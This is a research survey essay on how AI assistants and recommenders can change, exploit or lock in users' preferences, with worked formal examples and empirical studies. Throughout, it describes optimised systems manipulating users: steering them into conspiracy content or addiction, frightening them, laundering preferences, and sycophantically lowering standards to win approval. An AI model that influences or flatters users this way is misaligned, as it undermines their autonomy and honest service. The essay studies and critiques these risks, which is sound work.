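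A thought experiment based on the video game *Overcooked* shows how a system might change what a person wants. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person can put onions in pots or carry plates of finished soup to the counter. The person enjoys a job more each time they do it. If θ is how much they like the onion job, on a scale from 0 to 1, putting an onion in a pot moves θ halfway to 1, and carrying a plate to the counter moves it halfway to 0.

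Suppose the person starts by liking only plates. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes onions has more chances to enjoy the work. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the person from trying an onion, even when that would raise the team's score.

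The other failure is that initial reward can push people away from the preferences they started with. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to, and he would then hate being a poet. An assistant optimizing initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, because Derek initially scores that life highly, although as a poet he would score every step of it −10.

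Derek's ambition, like the young Parfit's, was not conditional on his continuing to have it, so someone who thinks past preferences can still matter could give it some weight. The initial reward objective goes much further, because it gives no weight to Derek's present wish to stop writing.

In a second example, the scores of the original and changed selves differ more. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. His score by his original standard rises from −1 to 0. But he now misses a higher target and worries about it all day, so his score by his new standard is −5.

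A score that ignores preference changes therefore removes only one motive for influence. The system no longer gains by making people's preferences easier to satisfy, but it still changes people when doing so produces the result favored by the preferences used for scoring. Natural-shifts reward has the same weakness. Derek would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so the reward still uses his ambitious preferences, and the assistant still pushes him into poetry. Final reward leads to an odder policy, in which the assistant keeps Derek writing until one step before the end and then stops, so that he becomes ambitious again in time to approve of everything he hated.

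Some objections to initial reward no longer apply after a person dies. Real-time reward would stop counting Ida's mother's preferences in 2023, since she no longer has a current self. Initial reward would keep scoring the house by her note. She can't change her mind, so the system can't override a later wish of hers, and it can't make her miserable as it did Derek. The remaining objections concern Ida and Tom, who have to live with the result.

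### Planning less far ahead, or further

Another way to reduce influence is to limit the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. Bob is safe from real-time reward if the system looks only two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why longer horizons are risky. It covers cases with a finite number of states and actions, no chance events, and two reward functions, where a particular action changes the person from the first to the second permanently. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. Influence eventually pays if, for some policy π and some positive ε,

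$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi'} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

The first term is the average after the change, starting from the state *s′* that the influence leads to. The second is the best average among the policies in $\Pi'$, which never change the person. If the first is higher, all optimal policies influence the person for every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof works because the penalty for influencing someone is fixed, while the benefit keeps growing. Suppose the assistant loses 60 points for annoying Ida while wearing her down, and afterwards she scores its service one point a day higher. Influencing her then raises its total score over any horizon longer than 60 days. If she were a hundred times harder to wear down, that would take 6,000 days, or about sixteen years. Making people harder to influence therefore lengthens the horizon required, but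 influence still raises the total if the horizon is long enough.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because doing nothing returns him to his original state, but similar arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also doesn't show that the influence is bad, since teaching someone to read could meet the same condition.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but some influence raises the system's reward immediately. In another example, a recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores well at first but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while a system that plans further ahead can take the later distrust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to account for this distrust may also be long enough for a system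 to learn that addicting its users increases its reward.

There may be no safe horizon in between. In one contrived case, influencing a person earns a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving them alone earns slightly more than 0 at the first step, then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore optimal when the horizon is an odd number of steps and suboptimal when it is even.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may pick one video at a time, apparently without planning, but choose the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are good enough, it ends up with the policy that planning over the whole session would have found. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified training loop and note that real recommenders are messier.

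### Giving every self a veto

Two of the eight objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid a bad policy in all three cases (Bob, Derek and clickbait), each time by sticking to the default.

ParetoUD starts from a test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every cognitive state the person could reach scores it at least as high as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

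$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy π when θ is used to score every step. If several policies pass, ParetoUD discards any that is worse than another passing policy for at least one self and better for none. The remaining policies are supposed to be safe to run because no self would prefer that the system didn't exist.

The test allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant can encourage either career. In either career, Taylor would prefer to have chosen it, but every self agrees that staying undecided is worst. So ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career without choosing between them, whereas constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor undecided.

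Only inaction passes for Bob, because the original Bob scores it at 10 per step, the most he ever gives, and each showing of conspiracy content lowers his total by 110. The trainer has to leave Diana on the couch for the same reason. Inaction always passes, since the test compares each option with inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing else passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is hard to follow for tutors and therapy chatbots, because people use them to change.

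The test also becomes stricter as the system gets better at influencing people, because every reachable self has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce. If some message could turn Taylor into a person who loves being undecided, that person's scores could block the encouragement even if the assistant never sent the message. An assistant that couldn't change Taylor in this way would be free to offer the encouragement.

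The answer also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A recommender has to show its users something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If Ida asks whether she can afford to keep the house, her assistant has no neutral reply either, because even refusing to answer may affect what she does.

ParetoUD isn't always cautious, either. In the hydration example, it permits the assistant to frighten the man into drinking more. Every self prefers drinking two units to drinking one. The anxious self is equally anxious in both outcomes it compares, so the anxiety cancels out. No self's reward function includes the loss from becoming anxious, although the man's own score falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess. Elsewhere, they suggest a change that might address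 the problem, which is to let reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another, so that the man could object to being frightened.

### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of an optimal policy when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences are changing, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to weigh a friend's earlier and later selves against each other. Societies also make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would want. Perhaps AI assistants can make acceptable trade-offs in the same way.

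The evidence is a set of small examples with invented numbers. One example is enough to show that an objective can fail, but the failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail. The examples assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes them, so incomplete knowledge can't be what makes the choice hard in these cases. Real designers would also have to learn all this from imperfect data.

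People can reject a policy without being able to rank every policy. Most could agree that a recommender shouldn't keep turning Bob back into a conspiracy theorist, even if they disagreed about Diana. The comparison with human helpers is a weaker argument. A friend who encourages Derek to write tries a few things and can see when he is miserable. Training searches through a huge number of policies and keeps whatever scores highest, so an objective that gives sensible results in ordinary cases may still have a highest-scoring policy that nobody would accept. A widely used system also repeats its mistakes with all its users, while a friend's bad judgement affects one person.

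The optimism is therefore more convincing for systems that don't pursue any one objective very hard. Even then, somebody has to judge what is acceptable. If designers ask users only afterwards, they are back to using final reward, or initial reward if they ask only beforehand. Requiring approval both times rules out converting Bob, who would object beforehand, and pushing Derek into poetry, which he would regret. It also rules out nudging Diana while she is tired, unless the trainer asked her permission on a day when she had energy.

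### Governing the path of change

Kanwal and Tran start from the problem ParetoUD leaves unresolved. They object that a test which mostly recommends inaction makes alignment trivial, and that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers intend. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, would govern how preferences change over time, and it includes the limit on influence from the example of Ida and the human financial adviser.

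They divide the person more finely than a DR-MDP does:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, *b* their beliefs, *a* the system's action and *m* the design of the interaction, such as how the system frames options or asks for feedback. Designers and institutions control *m*, so including it separates the influence of their choices from influence that the system learned to exert. Preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values.

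The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, but only among policies that satisfy the constraints. One constraint limits conflict between the layers:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon$$

$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers favour different actions in the current situation $s_t$, which consists of the world and the person's beliefs. The factor γ can give distant conflicts less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict allowed.

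The extra detail can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks the rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to go for a run needn't involve any falsehood. If Diana values her health, the nudge may also bring her momentary wants closer to her values. The two cases had the same scores, so the difference comes entirely from information that the DR-MDP left out. But the rule about beliefs wouldn't have protected Ida from constant, accurate reminders of what her house would sell for.

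Limiting influence also doesn't remove the incentive for it. Suppose the system estimates Bob's well-being from his current scores and runs for 20 steps. Each step he ends as a conspiracy theorist uses one unit of an influence budget of 5, and the limit on change per step allows the switch. The best policy is to leave him alone for 15 steps and convert him for the last five. The total is then 150 + 300 = 450, compared with 200 for never converting him. Bob would endorse the result at the end, so requiring later approval wouldn't prevent the conversion. The rule about factual beliefs would, provided the system could recognise the theories as false.

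Constructive Alignment is so far a framework without experiments. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow. They say each choice involves value judgements as well as empirical assumptions. They would also make the requirements stricter for systems with more influence, so a program that suggests a route home wouldn't need a model of its user's values. Matching the effort to the influence seems sensible, although designers would first have to estimate how much influence a system has.

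### What training on approval has done so far

Carroll and colleagues assume that designers want to benefit their users, but real developers may have other aims. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personal models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves its users towards preferences that are commercially or politically valuable to someone else. The system then appears to give people what they want, and any objective that relies on current or final preferences would count this as success.

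*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studied a language model trained to win the approval of a mixed group of users, some of whom were seeking validation without saying so. The model became more willing to endorse everyone, including users who were at fault in the situation they described. It could still distinguish them from users who weren't at fault, but it had lowered its standard for taking someone's side. An earlier study it cites found that a model trained on user feedback learns to target susceptible users when it can see their traits. Hiding those traits may therefore spread the problem to all users instead of preventing it.

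*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for one common type of training. It tested whether preference models, also called reward models, favour replies that could disempower people. If a user asks the assistant to make a value judgement for them, for example, a potentially disempowering reply simply gives a verdict, while other replies refuse, ask for the user's consent, or refer the user back to their own values. The test generated several replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger numbers of replies to select more strongly for high scores. The preference model did not strongly favour disempowering replies, although raw user feedback had suggested that it would.

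The prompts in that test were synthetic and didn't represent ordinary use. Both experiments concern how models respond, so neither shows that users came to want different things. *Who's in Charge?* warns that standard training may not reliably reduce disempowerment if preference data mainly record satisfaction in the moment, and proposes rewarding empowerment directly. An assistant trained this way might ask Ida what the house means to her before mentioning the price. But a user who has already thought hard about a decision may want a plain verdict, and a system trained to withhold one would also be overriding a preference.

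## How feedback between people and AI systems can hold values in place

A system can hold people's values in place even if its goal gives it no reason to. In the earlier examples of lock-in, the goal itself led the system to keep serving a user's first preferences or to freeze the list of people who counted. Feedback can have a similar effect whenever an assistant learns from people and they are influenced somewhat by the assistant, because each then learns partly from its own earlier influence on the other.

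### An assistant with an old picture of its user

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their model covers a whole population, whereas Kanwal and Tran consider how a system changes one user's preferences.

They represent a person's values as a list of numbers, *V*. The assistant keeps its own estimate of that list, *M*. A third list, *E*, represents the values that would best suit the person's circumstances, and it moves as circumstances change. At each step, the assistant revises its estimate:

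$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.05, the estimate is a moving average that discounts old values as fast as Son and colleagues' method discounts old answers when γ is 0.95. In that method, old answers affect only what the system predicts people want. In this model, the estimate also changes the person:

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \alpha\,[M(t)-V(t)] + w\,[E(t)-V(t)] + w_{soc}\,[\bar{V}(t)-V(t)] + \text{noise}$$

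α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *w* is how fast the user learns from their own circumstances. The third pull is towards $\bar{V}$, the average values of the user's neighbours in a social network. The noise stands for small random changes as people explore.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", on the grounds that people trust an assistant that closely reflects their values and so let it influence them. They accept that the name is unusual and that one could call α "influence" instead. Suppose Ida's assistant learned in 2016 that the house mattered to her. If it then spent years presenting every offer for the house as a threat to something she loved, it would pull her back towards the values she held in 2016.

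### How far behind the user falls

Leave out the neighbours and the noise, and let *E* move at a constant speed *v*. Eventually *V* and *M* also move at speed *v*, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves by λ(*V* − *M*) per step, so it can keep up only if

$$V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The user moves forward by *w*(*E* − *V*) per step and back by α(*V* − *M*), which is αv/λ. For the user to advance at speed *v*, the first amount must exceed the second by *v*:

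$$w(E-V) = v + \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E-V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The published derivation treats time as continuous and gives the distance as $v(\alpha+\lambda)/(\lambda w)$, which is the same expression rearranged.

Suppose *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1. Without influence from the assistant, the user stays 0.1 behind their circumstances, or ten steps. With an influence α of 0.2 and a learning rate λ of 0.05, the ratio α/λ is 4, and the user falls 0.5 behind, or fifty steps. The assistant's estimate is another 0.2 behind the user. The user's lag here depends on the ratio α/λ, so an assistant with the same influence but a learning rate of 0.2 would leave its user only 0.2 behind.

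The user's values lag here, but they still move. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for any positive α, λ and *w*, the user would catch up if circumstances stopped changing. After a single sudden change, a user with the numbers above needs about 134 steps to adjust by 90%, compared with 23 without the assistant. The delay is serious, but their term for it, "lock-in", suggests something more permanent.

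Values do get stuck if λ is zero, because the assistant never revises its estimate. With α at 0.2 and *w* at 0.1, the user's values move at a third of the speed of their circumstances, and the gap between the two grows without limit. An assistant that drew Ida towards her mother's recorded values would have this effect, because her mother can't supply any new ones.

### What the simulations add

The simulations add back the neighbours and the noise. They follow 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions, 40 concerning society as a whole and 20 the user's own community. Circumstances change in small random steps or in sudden jumps. When change was gradual, people's values fitted their circumstances less well at higher α. After a jump, people also took longer at higher α to regain 90% of their earlier utility, which in this model measures how well values fit. Recovery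 was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, as expected from the ratio in the formula.

In one 150-step run, an extreme jump came at step 30. A population with α at 0.1 soon recovered, while one with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but the run may have been too short. At the model's default learning rates, people with α at 0.5 would still have 37% of the adjustment left to make after 120 steps, and 10% after about 290.

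If everyone faces the same circumstances, social influence has no effect on the population's average values, because when a neighbour shifts one person's values, the neighbour's own values shift equally in the opposite direction. Where communities face different circumstances, strong social ties pull them all towards the overall average, which may suit none of them.

Several extensions make the lag worse. One covers people who get much of their information through the assistant. If its estimate of their values shapes half of what they learn about their circumstances, the lag in the worked example rises from 0.5 to 1.2. Another adds a fixed set of values, chosen by the developers, towards which every assistant leans. If two communities' circumstances suit values of +1 and −1 and the developers choose 0, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, with α, λ and *w* as before and a pull towards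 the developers' values as strong as λ. Unlike the lag, this effect is permanent, even if the communities' members never meet and their circumstances never change.

### The trust trap

One might expect people to drop an assistant that was holding them back. In the model, they don't, because they judge it by how well it matches them. The probability that someone uses their assistant is

$$P = e^{-\gamma (V-M)^2}$$

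where γ is their sensitivity to a mismatch. Since the gap between *V* and *M* settles at *v*/λ, it doesn't depend on α. An assistant with a lot of influence therefore seems just as accurate as one with none. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap: user and assistant agree closely with each other while both lose touch with the world.

The table uses the same *v* and *w* as before, with γ at its default of 5.

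| Influence α | Learning rate λ | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 82% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 99% |

When people use the assistant, it acts on its estimate of their values, which is even older than the values they currently hold. In the first two rows, raising α from 0 to 0.2 cuts the result from 0.86 to 0.42 under the default scoring, where a perfect fit earns 1. The user has no sign that the assistant is the cause. Flattery strengthens the trap by hiding the mismatch. If an assistant hides 90% of the mismatch, which here means shrinking the exponent to a tenth, the probability of use rises from 82% to 98%.

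The full trap is supposed to be a loop in which trust leads to more use, more use to more influence, and influence to closer agreement. The simulated equations contain only part of this loop, because they keep α the same however often people use the assistant. Someone who had almost stopped using it would still be influenced just as strongly. The model shows that a user can be satisfied with an assistant that slows them down, but it doesn't show that satisfaction makes the slowing worse.

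The lag can also be hard to see from outside. In another extension, laws and institutions respond to what people currently value, so when people change slowly, their institutions do too. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.1, society in the worked example changes at a speed of 0.005 without the assistants' influence and 0.0017 with it. But because both people and their circumstances have slowed down, the distance between them is now only 0.08, compared with the original 0.5, and anyone monitoring that distance would conclude that people were keeping up well.

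### The adaptive remedy, and the values it takes for granted

The proposed remedy is to let the assistant's influence fall when its user is far behind:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = -\eta\,\alpha\,\lVert V-E\rVert^2 + \kappa\,(\alpha_{target}-\alpha)$$

The first term reduces α at a rate set by η, and does so faster the further the user's values are from *E*. The second brings α back towards its normal level at rate κ. In a simulated jump, a user with α fixed at 0.8 stayed close to their old values, while one with adaptive influence moved away from them. Reducing α wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values and began to pull the user back once they had adapted and α had recovered. Raising λ while reducing α largely prevented this.

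Either rule requires the assistant to know *E*, the values its user ought to have. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need some substitute for it. Whoever chose the substitute would have a good deal of power, because they would decide when the assistant should encourage people to stay as they are and when it should let them change. Simply lowering α or raising λ requires no judgement about what users ought to value, although a higher λ also makes the assistant quicker to follow a user's passing mood.

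The same assumption affects what the model can show about past preferences. Suppose house prices have doubled and most of Ida's neighbours have sold. If *E* now favours selling, the model treats any remaining attachment to the house as a lag and lowers her score for it, though she might call it loyalty. Philosophers disagree about whether an old wish is a leftover or a commitment, but the model counts it as a leftover by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that circumstances could also shift in a harmful direction, for example towards weaker protection of human rights, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people.

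The formula still holds under this objection if *E* means only the values that people's circumstances push them towards, good or bad. It then measures how much an assistant slows movement towards those values. But the theorem that any positive α leaves people worse off fails, because it requires *E* to be the best values. The theorem also assumes that the assistant has no information except its user's past. If the assistant in the worked example also helped its user learn about the world five times as fast, raising *w* to 0.5, the lag would return to 0.1.

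It is unclear how large α is in practice. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This shows that AI systems can influence people, but it moved them away from what they already believed, whereas the influence in the model is towards it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied both sides of a conversation and found that people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's changed more. If α were a tenth of λ, the lag would grow by only 10%. But a single conversation can't show how much an assistant influences someone over ten years.

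### Counting the same evidence twice

Feedback can also entrench beliefs even when the system keeps no personal profile of the user. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that people and language models repeat one another's beliefs until a whole population is confident of something false.

Their formal model concerns a question with a correct answer, such as what it would cost to repair the roof of Ida's house. In it, *N* − 1 people and one AI system each make a new, imprecise observation at every step, so their confidence should grow steadily. People tell the system what they believe, and the system combines their reports and tells everyone the result. The system's trust in each person is $\lambda_1$, and each person's trust in the system is $\lambda_2$ (neither is the learning rate λ). When trust is 1, the listener accepts the speaker's stated confidence in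 full, and when it is 0.1, the listener counts only a tenth of it.

Suppose Ida reads that the roof repairs will cost about £10,000 and mentions it to the assistant. Later, partly because she said so, the assistant tells her that such repairs cost about £10,000. She takes this as independent confirmation and repeats the figure more confidently, which makes the assistant more confident too, although neither has learned anything new about the roof.

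Now follow one unit of confidence held by each person. The system receives $\lambda_1$ units from each of *N* − 1 people, and each person then accepts a share $\lambda_2$ of the total. A round trip therefore turns one unit into

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is 0.9, the echo fades, and after fifty round trips only 0.5% is left. If it is 1.1, the echo has grown 117-fold by then. Real observations add only a fixed amount of confidence at each step, so they soon count for almost nothing by comparison, and the group stops learning. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth when the product is at most 1 and almost never do when it is greater. They also ran 15 simulations at each of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 1.1, every one settled on a wrong answer. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for people's private estimates, which are averages of their own observations and always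 converge on the truth. The proof is about the beliefs they hold after listening to the system.)

With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition. With ten million, 0.0004 is enough. Both figures assume that the system's trust in each person stays the same as the number of people grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each person less in larger groups. If the system averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, $\lambda_1$ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal $\lambda_2$. Beliefs would then lock in only if people trusted the system more than themselves.

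In the theorem, "wrong" means not exactly right, so a hundred people who stopped learning after pooling several good observations each might be wrong by only a few pounds. More worryingly, they would be just as confident if the early observations had been poor, and later evidence would hardly change their minds.

The result applies to values only indirectly, because no observation could reveal whether Ida should keep the house. But if she would keep it at a repair cost of £10,000 and sell it at £60,000, a false belief about the cost can hold her preference in place for as long as she believes it. Double counting can also affect how a system adds up preferences. Suppose the assistant keeps reminding Ida of her mother's note until she says she would rather keep the house after all. A system that pools their records now has two wishes in favour, although the second exists only because the assistant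 repeated the first. A dead person's wish could therefore gain weight over time even under a rule meant to discount it.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in ordinary language by having a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics, taken from posts on a Reddit debating forum, included whether population decline will benefit future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In every round, the authority read the group's beliefs and responded, and then the simulated people updated their beliefs. Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

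On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the group was initially split into two sides, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the convergence held across eight runs.

The instructions made agreement likely. They told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, although its only source of information was the group. They also asked for an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and ruled out answering that the issue was complex. The simulated people received no new evidence about any topic. One model played everyone, so the 100 simulated people shared whatever leanings it had.

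*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that groups of language-model agents can lock into a wrong consensus just by following the majority. In the formal model, growing confidence drives lock-in, but in these groups, showing or hiding the agents' confidence made no difference. Larger groups, of up to 24 agents, did no better, though groups that were mostly right at the start tended to converge on the truth. So the Reddit simulation illustrates how a feedback loop could work in language, but agents can reach similar agreement by following the majority, and neither experiment tested people.

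### What the WildChat conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop among real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. People could use the models free on a website if they agreed to share what they wrote. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) dates the collection from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. Before the analysis, Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

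They measured how varied users' ideas were. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, over five million in all, and software sorted them into a tree of clusters within clusters. If |*T*| is the number of concepts in the tree and |*T*<sub>uv</sub>| the number in the smallest cluster that contains both *u* and *v*, two concepts picked at random from users' messages, diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

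The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster shared by any two contained a thousand concepts. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

If people were absorbing ideas from the models, diversity should fall over time. If the models were also absorbing ideas from people, the fall should speed up whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. The second test checks for a sudden change in the trend's slope on the date of a switch, since most other influences on users change gradually. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, their language and how long they had used the site. By convention, a result is statistically significant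 if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Test | Main measure of diversity | Five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend with GPT-4 | Fell (*p* < 0.05) | Generally fell |
| Trend with GPT-3.5 | Rose (*p* < 0.05) | Two rose and two fell significantly |
| Slope at switch to GPT-4-0125 | Turned down (*p* < 0.05) | Generally turned down |
| Slope at switch to GPT-3.5-0613 | Turned down (*p* < 0.05) | Generally turned down |
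| Slope at switch to GPT-3.5-0125 | Turned down (*p* < 0.05) | One turned down significantly, one turned up (*p* = 0.06) |
| Most active users after switches | Fell (*p* = 0.07) | All fell, two significantly |

Over time, people using GPT-4 raised a narrower range of moral, political and religious ideas, while people using GPT-3.5 raised a wider one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from users moving specialised, demanding tasks from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, but they say this wouldn't explain the large gap in value-laden ideas. They also found that diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light users. New users may be discovering more things to do with a chatbot, and those who find it unhelpful may leave.

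The results for version switches are more consistent and are the closest thing here to evidence of a loop, but they don't show what caused the change. A new version may differ in ability, style or what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could alter what people ask. The data also don't show that the models had learned from these users, so the argument relies on WildChat users resembling ChatGPT users in general. For the most active users, the two significant results had *p*-values of 0.030 and 0.035, which is weak evidence given six overlapping measures, any of which could have produced a significant result by chance. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and want randomised experiments.

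The measure also records what people talk about, which isn't the same as what they think. If everyone stopped asking about religion and argued fiercely about tax, measured diversity would fall even as disagreement grew.

### Other records of how people use chatbots

Later studies haven't repeated this analysis, but some bear on it. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months of 2024 and compared them with a larger release of WildChat. Copilot users changed considerably as a group but very little individually, because most of the overall trend came from new users with different habits. New users could also account for most of the overall trends in WildChat, though they wouldn't explain the results for the most active users.

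Individual Copilot users narrowed what they used the chatbot for, with the number of different purposes and subjects falling by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their activity. In WildChat, low- and middle-activity users broadened their use, and the most active showed no significant change. Habit could explain the narrowing without any feedback loop. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat contains an unusual number of expert users and identifies people only by hashed IP addresses, so two people can be counted as one, or one person as two. Their study sorts use into nine purposes and thirty subjects, which are too broad to show a shift in someone's moral views.

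Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found a trend in the opposite direction. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had obtained their data using their legal right to it. An index of the variety of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If the simplest version of the lock-in hypothesis were correct, a new model should have reduced variety. The participants were committed users, with at least 100 conversations each, and the rise came after the WildChat conversations that Qiu and colleagues analysed.

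Both findings could be right, because one person's range can grow while a population's range shrinks. If Ida starts asking ChatGPT about her health and finances as well as her work, her range grows. If millions of people do the same and get similar advice, their ideas may still become more alike. Karnam and colleagues also found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. That gives a model more opportunities to influence people, although following a suggestion about what to discuss next is very different from adopting a value.

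Whether personal assistants would help depends on whether the worry is that people become too alike or that each person's values stop changing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who share a language model and finds that personalisation can preserve differences between them. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, an assistant that listens to only one person also makes lock-in harder, because $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ must then exceed 1, whereas a smaller product is enough when there are more people. But in the Google DeepMind model, personal assistants hold people to their earlier values. *MemBubble* (2026) studies how an assistant's memory of earlier conversations makes its answers less varied, but it uses fixed histories, so it doesn't test what happens when those answers change the user and then the memory. If Ida and Tom each had their own assistant,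 they might keep disagreeing about the house for years after they would otherwise have agreed. They might agree sooner if they shared one, though perhaps on the wrong price for the roof.
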